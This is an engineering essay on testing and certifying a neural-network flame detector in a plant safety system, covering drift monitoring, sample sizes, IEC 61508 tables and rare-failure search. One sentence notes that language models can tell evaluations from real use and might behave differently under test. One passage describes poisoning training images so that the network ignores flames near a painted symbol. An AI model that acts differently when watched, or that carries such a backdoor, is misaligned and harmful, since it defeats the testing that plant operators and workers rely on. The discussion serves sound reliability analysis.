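In *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) recommend that a test resemble a real demand as closely as possible and include the entire safety function. If technicians test only part of the function, they should count only that part as tested. When they use a lamp to test a network that detects flames, its response is no evidence that it recognises a burning fuel leak in fog.

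### Changes that nobody recorded

People sometimes change something without realising that a learned component depends on it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the Mayo Clinic monitor 17 image-analysis algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm's weekly count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. Changes to the technical architecture cut off another algorithm.

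A third algorithm failed repeatedly on images from a new type of scanner because they were larger and had thinner slices than those from the older scanners. Individual error reports showed no pattern, and staff identified the cause only in an annual review.

These failures were comparatively easy to notice because the algorithms produced no output. Cook and colleagues distinguish them from cases where a program finishes normally but gives a poor result, which only a person can identify. Medical staff look at the algorithms' output every day, but nobody reviews the flame detector's millions of "no flame" results.

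An unrecorded change to the detector's software is easier to find. Technicians can calculate a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly differ if any part of a file has changed, and compare it with the approved value. The checksum should cover the settings and the code that prepares images, because a change to the brightness correction could alter the detector's output without changing the weights. Hauge and Lundteigen say that plants should always treat a software change as a modification of the safety system and should use access controls to prevent unapproved changes.

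### Drift detection without labels

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a learned component receives, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answers. A new floodlight would change the inputs to the flame detector. Most programs that detect distribution shift, called drift detectors, compare recent inputs with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Many need no labels, so nobody has to establish the right answer for each input.

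Methods for detecting model deterioration without labels vary greatly in how well they work. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on data known to make a model perform worse. Each method received 10, 20 or 50 unlabelled examples and had a target false alarm rate of 10 percent. With 50 pictures from a newer version of a standard image collection, the methods detected the deterioration in 4 to 83 percent of trials, depending on the method. Raising alarms at random in 10 percent of trials would have detected more than the lowest-scoring method did. With 50 tissue images from different hospitals, the range was 23 to 99 percent.

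Nguyen and colleagues' own method, one of the eight, detected 74 percent of cases on the pictures and 99 percent on the tissue images. It generates many slightly different versions of the network's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most with the original, and measures how often their answers differ. It raises the alarm when that rate is unusually high. Results varied considerably between runs on a smaller set of heart disease data, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs careful tuning.

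False alarms also matter, since staff who receive too many will stop investigating them. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five drift detection methods for 30 simulated days on census data without any drift. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the drift introduced later. Singh recommends a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, although the detailed tables show the same number with and without it. Census records are much simpler than images, so these results are more useful as a warning about calibration than as a guide to choosing a method for a camera.

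Even a well-calibrated detector may monitor the wrong quantity. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while three kinds of label-free monitor gave no reliable signal. A monitor that used labels raised an alarm soon after performance began to decline, but a one-week delay in the labels delayed the alarm by a week.

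This problem is especially serious for the flame detector, because nearly every frame a drift detector could examine shows the plant without a fire, while the miss rate depends only on frames with a fire. If the plant switched to hydrogen, whose flame is almost invisible in daylight, everyday images would look the same and the drift detector would have no change to detect. A newly painted tank might trigger an alarm without affecting the miss rate. Drift detection is still worth having, because a clouded lens or a new floodlight does alter everyday images, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the network still recognises flames.

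### How many fresh flames a test needs

Repeated tests on labelled demands can directly show a drop in performance. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked sensitivity, the share of cancers that a model finds, with a chart that adds up small shortfalls from batch to batch. After batch 100, the researchers added more patients from groups for which the model performed worse, and the chart showed a lasting drop in sensitivity. The method needs a steady supply of confirmed cancers, and fires at the plant are too rare to provide a comparable supply of labelled demands.

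*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats such monitoring as a hypothesis test, so the required number of cases can be calculated in advance. Suppose the plant wants to know if the network's miss rate has doubled from p₀ = 0.002 to p₁ = 0.004. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, which statisticians call the power of the test. The usual approximation for the number of flames is:

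n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 4,000

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 percent figures. Because misses come in whole numbers, an exact calculation requires somewhat more flames. On average, 4,600 flames would produce about 9 misses if the miss rate had not changed and about 18 if it had doubled. Raising an alarm at 15 or more misses meets both conditions. Testing for an improvement as well would require nearly 5,000 flames by the approximate formula.

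A plant that has one fire in ten years would take 46,000 years to collect 4,600 fires, and a thousand such plants would take 46 years. Pooling records from many plants works much better for hardware. Hauge and Lundteigen calculate that 500 smoke detectors with the same failure rate as the flame detector's hardware should produce about four dangerous undetected failures a year. A plant can compare this with the number its tests reveal. A thousand flame detectors would have about nine such hardware failures a year, but their networks would miss a real fire only once in five years.

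The plant would therefore have to stage the flames. At ten minutes each, 4,600 flames would take about 770 hours, and the plant would have to repeat them each time it checked for a new change.

Less ambitious tests need far fewer flames. Detecting a tenfold increase in the miss rate, from 0.002 to 0.02, takes about 150 flames, with an alarm at two misses. A plant can also test for a known weakness. If the network's miss rate for low-sun flames doubled from 20 to 40 percent, about 35 flames staged against a low sun would be enough to detect the change, even though the overall miss rate would rise only from 0.002 to 0.0038. Running both tests every year seems sensible, though they would still not detect a moderate increase in a condition that nobody suspected.

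### Whether staged flames resemble real ones

The calculation assumes that the staged flames are a fair sample of real fires. Technicians are likely to use the same burner in the same few places, on dry weekdays when the fuel is shut off. If they never tested against a low sun, they would leave out the condition that accounts for 0.0018 of the detector's 0.002 miss rate. The detector would then miss about one flame in 4,600 on average, and the technicians could conclude that the network was roughly ten times better than it is.

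Artificial images avoid the danger of starting a real fire, but they can differ greatly from real ones. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (2025) describes models trained on images made by placing smoke cut from real photographs onto backgrounds without smoke. The models performed poorly on real smoke, and established techniques for adapting them did not close the gap between artificial and real images.

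Real images from a different source can also change the results. *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026) describes fire classifiers trained on one collection of images and tested on another. Their performance varied more on the unfamiliar collection, where even the best model misclassified about 8 percent of the images. Both studies concern wildfires and measure how well training carries over, which is not quite the same as testing whether a staged test predicts performance in a real fire. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that one kind of flame image can stand in for another.

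A plant can make its staged flames more representative of real fires by varying the fuel, the size and position of the flame, the weather and the time of day. It can also run the network on recordings of real fires from other sites and compare the scores with those for staged flames. If the scores for real fires are generally lower, the staged flames are too easy. Similar scores are reassuring only for the kinds of fire in the recordings.

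### Retesting after retraining

If the developers retrain the network to recognise low-sun flames, the earlier test results no longer apply, because retraining can also introduce new misses. For example, if the old version missed nine of 4,600 staged flames, the plant can't assume that rate for the new version. After a hardware repair such as replacing a valve, however, a technician can normally still rely on earlier tests of the camera.

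A regression test recovers part of the old evidence. The developers run recorded images through the new version and look for flames that the old version detected and the new one misses. Because recordings are easy to reuse, the developers can repeat the test after every round of training. Any newly missed flame is a clear warning.

Running both versions on the same images also limits how far their miss rates can differ. The two rates can differ only because of flames on which the verdicts differ, so:

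|p_new − p_old| ≤ probability that the two verdicts on a flame differ

If the two versions disagree on 5 of 10,000 recorded flames, their miss rates on similar flames probably differ by at most about 0.0005. The developers can then apply much of what they knew about the old version to the new one, with an allowance for sampling error. If the versions disagree on 200 flames, the miss rates could differ by as much as 0.02, which is ten times the detector's original miss rate, and the old result is of little use unless someone examines the disagreements.

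The recordings must not have been part of the training data, or the network may do well on them because it was trained on them. If developers try many versions and keep the one that scores best on the regression set, its score will be partly due to luck with those images, even if none of them was used in training. The developers therefore need a second set that they use only for the final assessment. Stored images also cannot represent a camera or fuel that the plant introduced later, so some tests with new flames are still necessary.

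### Components that change or vary between tests

Some learned components continue to train during operation, so the version in use may differ from the one that passed the last test. Continued training can also interfere with monitoring. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines classifiers made of decision trees that adjust to incoming data while a separate program monitors their error rate. When the data changed, the error rate rose, but small updates to the trees removed 98.6 percent of the temporary increase, often leaving the monitor too little evidence to raise an alarm.

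Quick recovery is good for accuracy, but it leaves the operator unaware that the component has changed. The monitors also could not detect a rise in the error rate of less than 12 percentage points without too many false alarms. Doubling the flame detector's miss rate would raise it by only 0.2 percentage points.

Other components can give different outputs for the same input even though their weights are frozen. Language models, for example, usually choose each word partly at random. In the formula for the miss rate, the indicator I(x), which is 0 or 1, then becomes a probability q(x) between 0 and 1:

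p = ∫ q(x) · Op(x) dx

Passing once on a stored input no longer guarantees passing the next time. If the component fails on an input one time in five, as with the low-sun flames, the tester needs 14 repetitions for a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same average miss rate can also arise in two ways. A component might fail every time on 0.2 percent of inputs, or it might fail 0.2 percent of the time on every input. Running it three times and taking the majority verdict would not help in the first case. In the second, if the runs were independent, it would reduce the miss rate from 2 in 1,000 to about 12 in a million. Repeating each test input several times shows which kind of component the tester has.

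All these calculations assume that a component responds to a test as it would to a similar real demand. But *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that several leading language models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance. A model that can tell the difference could behave differently in tests than in real use.

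## How much reliability failure-free testing can show

The tests described so far mainly look for changes, but before a plant installs the flame detector, its engineers need an upper limit on the miss rate. The usual evidence is a long run of flames that the network detected without a miss. A short formula converts the length of the run into a limit, but it treats the miss rate as a probability, and some engineers deny that a systematic fault can have one.

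### Whether a systematic fault can have a failure probability

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, find both sides partly right. Software by itself is either correct or incorrect, so a reliability figure for it is meaningless. But in use it receives an unpredictable series of inputs from the outside world and handles some of them wrongly, so its errors occur at random.

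*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same idea to estimate failure probabilities from a program's record in use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a passage from the later published version of that paper, in which Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances return. The uncertainty is about when an input that causes a failure will arrive.

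The simplest model of this kind is a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of failure every time. Drawing balls from an urn is an example if two in every 1,000 balls are black and each ball goes back before the next draw. The colours are fixed, like a frozen network's verdicts, and only the draw is random. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that researchers have developed this view of software for more than forty years and have applied it successfully to protection systems in British nuclear plants.

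Daniels and Tudor reject the model for most software. They argue that the probability of success is rarely the same for each execution, so the calculations create too much confidence. They prefer careful requirements and mathematical proof, backed by testing. (Tudor's company develops a proof tool.) Standards also differ. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, warns that developing software to one of its levels does not give that software a failure rate. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4.

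### The objections applied to a frozen network

Daniels and Tudor's first objection concerns memory. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it works perfectly 65,535 times and then is certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they never defined a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome, and engineers who want to use the Bernoulli model clear the memory before each one. The flame network processes one image at a time and stores nothing between them, so it meets this condition without a reset. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no stored state.

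The device around the network may still have a memory. For example, the camera might adjust its exposure over several seconds, or the valve might close only after five positive frames in a row. In that case, each trial should be a whole fire, starting with the device in its normal state.

Their second objection is that a program's surroundings change. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure and crash on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that the test included no leap day, so no sound model would have given much confidence that the program could handle one. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the example a textbook sampling mistake.

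The reply is correct, but only if engineers know what the inputs are. Ladkin himself describes a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals. The manufacturer had said the radar did not use those signals, but one small component did. A camera's input includes everything in view, and nobody can list in advance which features of a scene affect the network. Of all the objections, this one is the strongest against a learned component.

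Daniels and Tudor also note that defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80 percent of the components had no known defects, and the rest contained all of them. Ladkin does not see how this affects the model. He is right for independent demands, because the miss rate depends on the total probability of the failure region, not its shape. Clustering matters when testers use many similar inputs, such as successive frames of one fire. It also matters after a miss, because other misses under similar conditions are then more likely.

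If a component has no memory and the inputs come from the same profile, running a million copies for an hour each provides as much evidence as running one copy for a million hours. Similarly, testing a thousand copies of a network on one fire each provides as much evidence as testing one copy on a thousand fires. The further objection that such tests are not equivalent therefore does not apply to these components.

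Finally, Daniels and Tudor mention hidden modes, including ones planted by an attacker. Ladkin would count these like any other fault if their triggers arrive by chance, but he concedes that other triggers are hard to model. An attacker could tamper with the flame network's training images so that it ignores flames near a certain painted symbol, and then choose when to paint the symbol. Tests with ordinary flames could not put an upper limit on that risk, however many the network passed.

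Daniels and Tudor support their alternative with aviation's record. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements under the aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive but observe that citing it is also a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. The record also transfers poorly to the flame detector, because it concerns software that correctly implements written requirements, and the flame network has no such requirements.

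### The number of failure-free demands

If the network misses each flame with probability p, it catches n independent flames in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the plant wants to show that p is below 0.001. A network exactly at that limit would catch 100 flames in a row about 90 percent of the time, so 100 successes prove little. The testers therefore choose n large enough that a network at the limit would pass only rarely. With α as the acceptable chance of passing:

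(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, n is 2,995. Statisticians then claim 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.001. For 99 percent confidence, n is 4,603. When p is small, n is approximately 3/p for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 percent.

The test of 2,995 flames would almost always reject the flame network, whose true miss rate of 0.002 would let it pass only about once in 400 attempts. But the test would also reject many networks that meet the limit. A network with a miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.0001 would pass only 74 percent of the time.

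Testers can allow for a miss if they plan for it. With one miss permitted, the condition becomes:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

This raises the number of flames needed for 95 percent confidence from 2,995 to about 4,740. The testers must choose the rule before they start. If they plan for 2,995 flames and extend the test to 4,740 only if they see exactly one miss, a network at the limit can pass at either point, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

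### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies this calculation to existing software, as guidance rather than a requirement. The table below recalculates the annex's figures, which the standard rounds to multiples of 3 and 4.6.

| SIL | Failure probability to rule out | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
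| 4 | 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.0×10⁹ | 4.6×10⁹ |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.0×10⁸ | 4.6×10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3.0×10⁷ | 4.6×10⁷ |
| 1 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 3.0×10⁶ | 4.6×10⁶ |

The hours apply to functions in high or continuous demand, with failure-rate limits from 10⁻⁹ per hour at SIL 4 to 10⁻⁶ at SIL 1. Daniels and Tudor's copy of the table gives 4.6×10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99 percent confidence. This must be a misprint for 4.6×10⁶, since 99 percent confidence requires more hours than the 3×10⁶ for 95 percent.

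Littlewood and Strigini criticise the table for using two-sided confidence intervals, when a user only wants to know that the failure probability is not too high. But the table's figures are correct for a one-sided limit. Two-sided intervals would give multiples of about 3.7 and 5.3.

Each row uses the strict end of its SIL band. A function qualifies for SIL 2 with a PFD anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01, but the table requires evidence that the PFD is below 0.001. Ladkin and Littlewood's own tables use the loose end, so they require only about 300 demands for SIL 2 at 95 percent confidence, a tenth of the number here. The flame network's miss rate lies inside the SIL 2 band, but the network would almost certainly fail the test with 2,995 flames and would pass one with 299 flames about 55 percent of the time.

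The strict end of the range leaves a useful margin over the literal requirement, which is the loose end, because the valve and the camera share one PFD limit and no set of test flames matches the plant exactly. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should simply look up a number in Annex D and apply it, though consultants often describe clients who want to.

### What counts as a demand

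Salako and Zhao (2022) note that assessors often assume that trials are independent and have a constant failure probability, because the assumption is mathematically convenient and makes the observed failure rate converge on the true one. Whether real tests satisfy the assumption depends on how the testers choose the demands.

Video makes it easy to count too many. Suppose the developers have a million frames from 200 recorded fires and the network recognises the flame in every one. If the frames were independent, the miss rate per frame would be below 0.000003 with 95 percent confidence. If only the fires count, the limit is 0.015. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of observations in such groups as:

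n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of frames, m is the number per fire and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same fire. With 5,000 frames per fire, the million frames are equivalent to about 222 independent frames if the correlation is 0.9, and about 400 if it is 0.5. The sensible choice is to count fires, which are also the demands the PFD refers to.

The demands must also come from the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs be identical to that of past inputs, "not merely similar". In their example, a particular input switches a program into a maintenance mode. If that input never occurs in the old records but does occur in the new application, the program will fail there even though everything else matches.

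No plant can meet this condition literally with a camera. It can, however, limit the effect of a known difference. If no kind of flame is more than k times as common at the plant as in the test, the miss rate at the plant is at most k times the rate under test conditions:

p_plant ≤ k · p_test

In the west-facing example, flames against a low sun are ten times as common as in the original profile, so a tested limit of 0.001 supports a limit of only 0.01 at that site. If the test omitted a kind of flame, k has no upper limit and the test provides no evidence about that kind. Including a few examples of every plausible condition is therefore more useful than adding thousands of flames of a common type.

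Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect detection of failures. With staged flames this is fairly easy, since the technician knows when the burner is lit. With recordings, a reviewer has to decide whether there is a flame, and will misjudge some of the same images as the network. If reviewers overlook one miss in five, the testers need 3,744 flames instead of 2,995 to support the same limit. The test equipment can also hide a miss, for example by recording that the valve closed when a false alarm had already closed it.

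Finally, the component must stay the same throughout testing. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs. One runs for 10,000 hours without failure, while the other fails ten times in that period and its developers fix each defect. Neither has any known defects at the end, but the second probably has more undiscovered ones. If developers retrain the flame network after a miss, the failure-free count returns to zero unless the old and new versions rarely disagree.

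### Ultra-high reliability

The number of test demands needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for some systems it is too large to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single test unit would run for more than a million years before failing, and with 10,000 units the first failure would still take 114 years.

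Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward shortens testing less than developers might hope. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with data from a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

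Their best-known result concerns a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible at the start, the belief about λ after the run has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over that belief gives:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

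The same holds approximately for demands. A network that has detected 2,995 flames without a miss has about an even chance of detecting the next 2,995 without one. This is consistent with 95 percent confidence in a miss rate below 0.001, because even a network that misses only 1 flame in 5,000 has a 45 percent chance of at least one miss in the next 2,995.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They reject many readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. As computers became faster, large numbers of simulated tests became practical, and the main doubt moved from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the check that decides whether each result is correct can be trusted.

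High reliability is easier to demonstrate for safety functions that are rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to demonstrate even the aircraft requirement in 16 days. They add that judging each answer often takes much longer than running the program. The software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed only a PFD no worse than 0.001, because a second, hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

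The flame detector resembles the reactor system in this respect. Running 2,995 recorded fires through the network would take little computing time, and staging that many at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours. The hard part is finding or making 2,995 fires that vary the way real ones do. A SIL 4 claim would require about 300,000. Simulations designed to produce rare failures can reduce the number of runs, but they require a trustworthy model of how often each condition arises.

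### Miles of driving

A self-driving car faces hazards continuously, so its developers count miles instead of demands. Daniels and Tudor cite Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by the research organisation RAND of how many miles it would take to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's reliability. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure for illustration. The failure-free formula then requires roughly 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that a car does better. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to drive that far.

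As with the flames, a good system can easily fail this test. A car with half the fatal crash rate of human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A test that allows some fatal crashes and gives such a car an 80 percent chance of passing needs about 2 billion miles.

A thousand cars would cover 300 million miles in 16 months, but the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. If the company updated it every two months, each version would drive only about 37 million miles. Miles driven in a dry city with wide streets are also weak evidence of how reliable the software is in snow.

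Testing can show a low rate of less serious crashes much sooner. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough, and the thousand cars would cover that distance in five days. A low injury rate is encouraging but does not prove a low death rate, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions at junctions and still fail to see a pedestrian at night.

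### Adding earlier evidence

The calculation so far ignores what the developers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior belief about the miss rate, which is then updated with each result. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability that the claim is true, whereas classical confidence describes only how often a bad component would pass. Choosing the prior is difficult because engineers can rarely say how plausible they find every possible miss rate.

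Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only one belief they can defend, then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it. Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter cites several papers on combining different kinds of evidence, including Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

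Suppose the flame network's developers are 90 percent sure, before testing, that its miss rate is at most 0.0001. They want to be 95 percent sure that it is at most 0.001. In the least favourable case, the 90 percent sits exactly at 0.0001, the value in the good range at which a long clean run is least likely. The remaining 10 percent sits just above 0.001, the value in the bad range at which a clean run is most likely. After n flames without a miss:

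confidence that p ≤ 0.001 = 0.9(0.9999)ⁿ / [0.9(0.9999)ⁿ + 0.1(0.999)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 percent at n = 830. The prior belief has saved more than 2,000 flames compared with the classical test.

The saving depends on the starting confidence of 90 percent. A reviewer who started at 70 percent would be 83 percent confident after the same 830 flames. One who started at 50 percent would need 3,270 flames, more than the classical test requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything the engineer has not stated.

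The larger problem arises if the belief is wrong. The example network actually misses 2 flames in 1,000, so it would have a 19 percent chance of catching 830 in a row and passing, compared with a 0.25 percent chance of passing the classical test. A single miss would remove all support for the claim, because the developers' statement is compatible with a belief that the good network never misses, and in that case any miss proves that they have the bad one.

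A prior of 90 percent is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90 percent requires eight successes. For the flame network, each success would be an earlier network with a miss rate of at most 0.0001, and showing this for even one network would take about 30,000 flames. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because a new project is seldom exactly like the old ones.

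For conventional software, developers sometimes argue that a simple, carefully checked program may have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice is best seen as evidence for this "probability of perfection". Few people would make this argument for a network that has to recognise every possible flame. Earlier evidence can still shorten the test of a learned component, but it should come from measured results on similar networks, and the developers should publish how the result changes for people who trust that evidence less.

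### Charging the network's errors to the hardware budget

Once engineers have a limit on the miss rate, they must decide where it belongs in the safety calculation. Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating it as part of the allowance for random failures (*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). They argue that most learned components are statistical models fitted to data, so they inherently have an error probability and should use up some of the permitted PFD.

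Their example is a SIL 1 function, which may have a PFD of up to 0.1. They give half of this to the hardware and half to a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, and the dangerous error is to call a "left" object "right". The classifier's share is divided again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

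Here α is the probability of the dangerous error. Nobody knows the true mean and spread of the measurements, so Braband and Schäbe calculate α from pessimistic estimates of both. Each estimate has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, hence the 2γ.

For the flame detector, SIL 2 permits a PFD of 0.01 and the hardware accounts for 0.0044, so the proposal leaves 0.0056 for the network. Showing a miss rate below 0.0056 with 95 percent confidence takes 534 flames without a miss. The network's miss rate of 0.002 is well below the limit, but the network would pass this test only 34 percent of the time. A test with 1,900 flames that accepts up to five misses gives the same confidence, and the network would pass it about 80 percent of the time.

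The main advantage is that the total includes the network's errors. A fixed share also gives developers a target to test against. This is realistic for the flame network because a few misses in a thousand are frequent enough to measure, whereas a fault in a short conventional program may be far too rare.

The objection is that these errors are not random in the sense the hardware budget assumes. With a frozen network, only the fires are random, although Braband and Schäbe write of "random behavior of the software itself". Hardware failures in separate units are largely independent, so a second detector greatly reduces their effect. Treating the network's misses the same way would mean multiplying 0.002 by itself for two detectors, which gives 0.000004, but the true figure for identical networks viewing the same image would still be 0.002.

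A site can also be badly protected even when the average is acceptable. At the west-facing plant the miss rate is 0.02, which exceeds the whole SIL 2 limit even if the hardware never fails. And if the share of the budget is generous, developers could be tempted to accept errors they could have found and removed.

These problems are stronger objections to the label than to the number. The engineers could enter the miss rate on its own line, as the PDS method does with test-independent failures. They would still follow the usual rules against systematic faults, and each site would need its own miss rate.

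Braband and Schäbe call their classifier an academic example because they assumed the true distributions, and they know of no published, complete safety argument for any application of artificial intelligence. They also warn that counting errors is not enough, since some errors matter more than others. They challenge other researchers to produce a safety argument for a classifier that separates points on a plane when nobody knows how the points arose. A flame detector's images have many thousands of dimensions instead of two.

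## Searching for rare inputs that cause failure

A test on randomly drawn flames can put a limit on the network's miss rate, but it is a slow way to find out which flames the network misses. The rarer the failures, the worse this gets. Monte Carlo simulation, the plainest method, draws n demands at random from the operational profile and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

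relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

An error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures in the sample. At the flame network's miss rate of 0.002, collecting that many takes 50,000 flames. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, it takes 10⁸ demands, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 99 percent chance of containing no failures.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by simulating 2,000 random variations of a motorway scene. The simulations took 26 hours, and none ended in a collision. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take about 150 years.

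### What makes an input rare

Some inputs are rare because they contain an unusual object. Copper salts turn a flame green, for example, and the training images may not include a green flame. A computer search is little help in finding such cases, because a simulator contains only the objects somebody built into it. Incident records and people with long experience of fires are better sources of such cases.

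Other rare inputs are combinations of ordinary conditions. Suppose 1 percent of fires start against a low sun, 1 percent behind steam and 1 percent half hidden by a pipe. If these conditions are independent, all three coincide in one fire in a million. They may well not be independent, since cold mornings bring both a low sun and thick steam, and the combination would then be more common than that. Searches in a simulator suit this kind of input best, because each condition is a setting that a program can change.

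The component may also fail in small regions of the input space, which Dong and colleagues warn about, where a slight change to an ordinary-looking image flips the output. Each region is so specific that the camera will almost certainly never produce an image in it, but nobody knows the combined probability of all the regions.

Search methods differ in what they produce. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks, which are finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third gives engineers a number they can use in a PFD calculation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating this probability can also find failures, including the most likely one, in the process.

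### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common. It then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the distortion:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

As before, I(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and Op is the operational profile. If an input is 50 times as likely under q as under Op, a miss on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

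In the flame detector example, the network misses one in five of the flames that start against a low sun, which make up 1 percent of all flames, and it misses no others. If the developers simulate 1,000 flames and put half of them against a low sun, they can expect about 100 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.002, which is correct. Its relative standard error is about 9.5 percent. Ordinary random sampling would need about 55,000 flames for the same precision.

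The method yields a probability and examples of misses that the developers can study, but choosing a good q requires some idea of where the failures are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, warns of under-coverage, where q gives too little probability to failures that matter under the real distribution, so their weights become enormous.

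Suppose the network also misses every flame behind a certain kind of steam, which is present in 1 fire in 1,000. The true miss rate is then 0.003. If q produces this steam only once in 100,000 flames, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the 1,000 simulated flames includes it. In that case the estimate stays near 0.002, and the 100 low-sun misses make it look precise. If one such flame does appear, it has a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. If q never produces the steam, no number of samples will correct the error.

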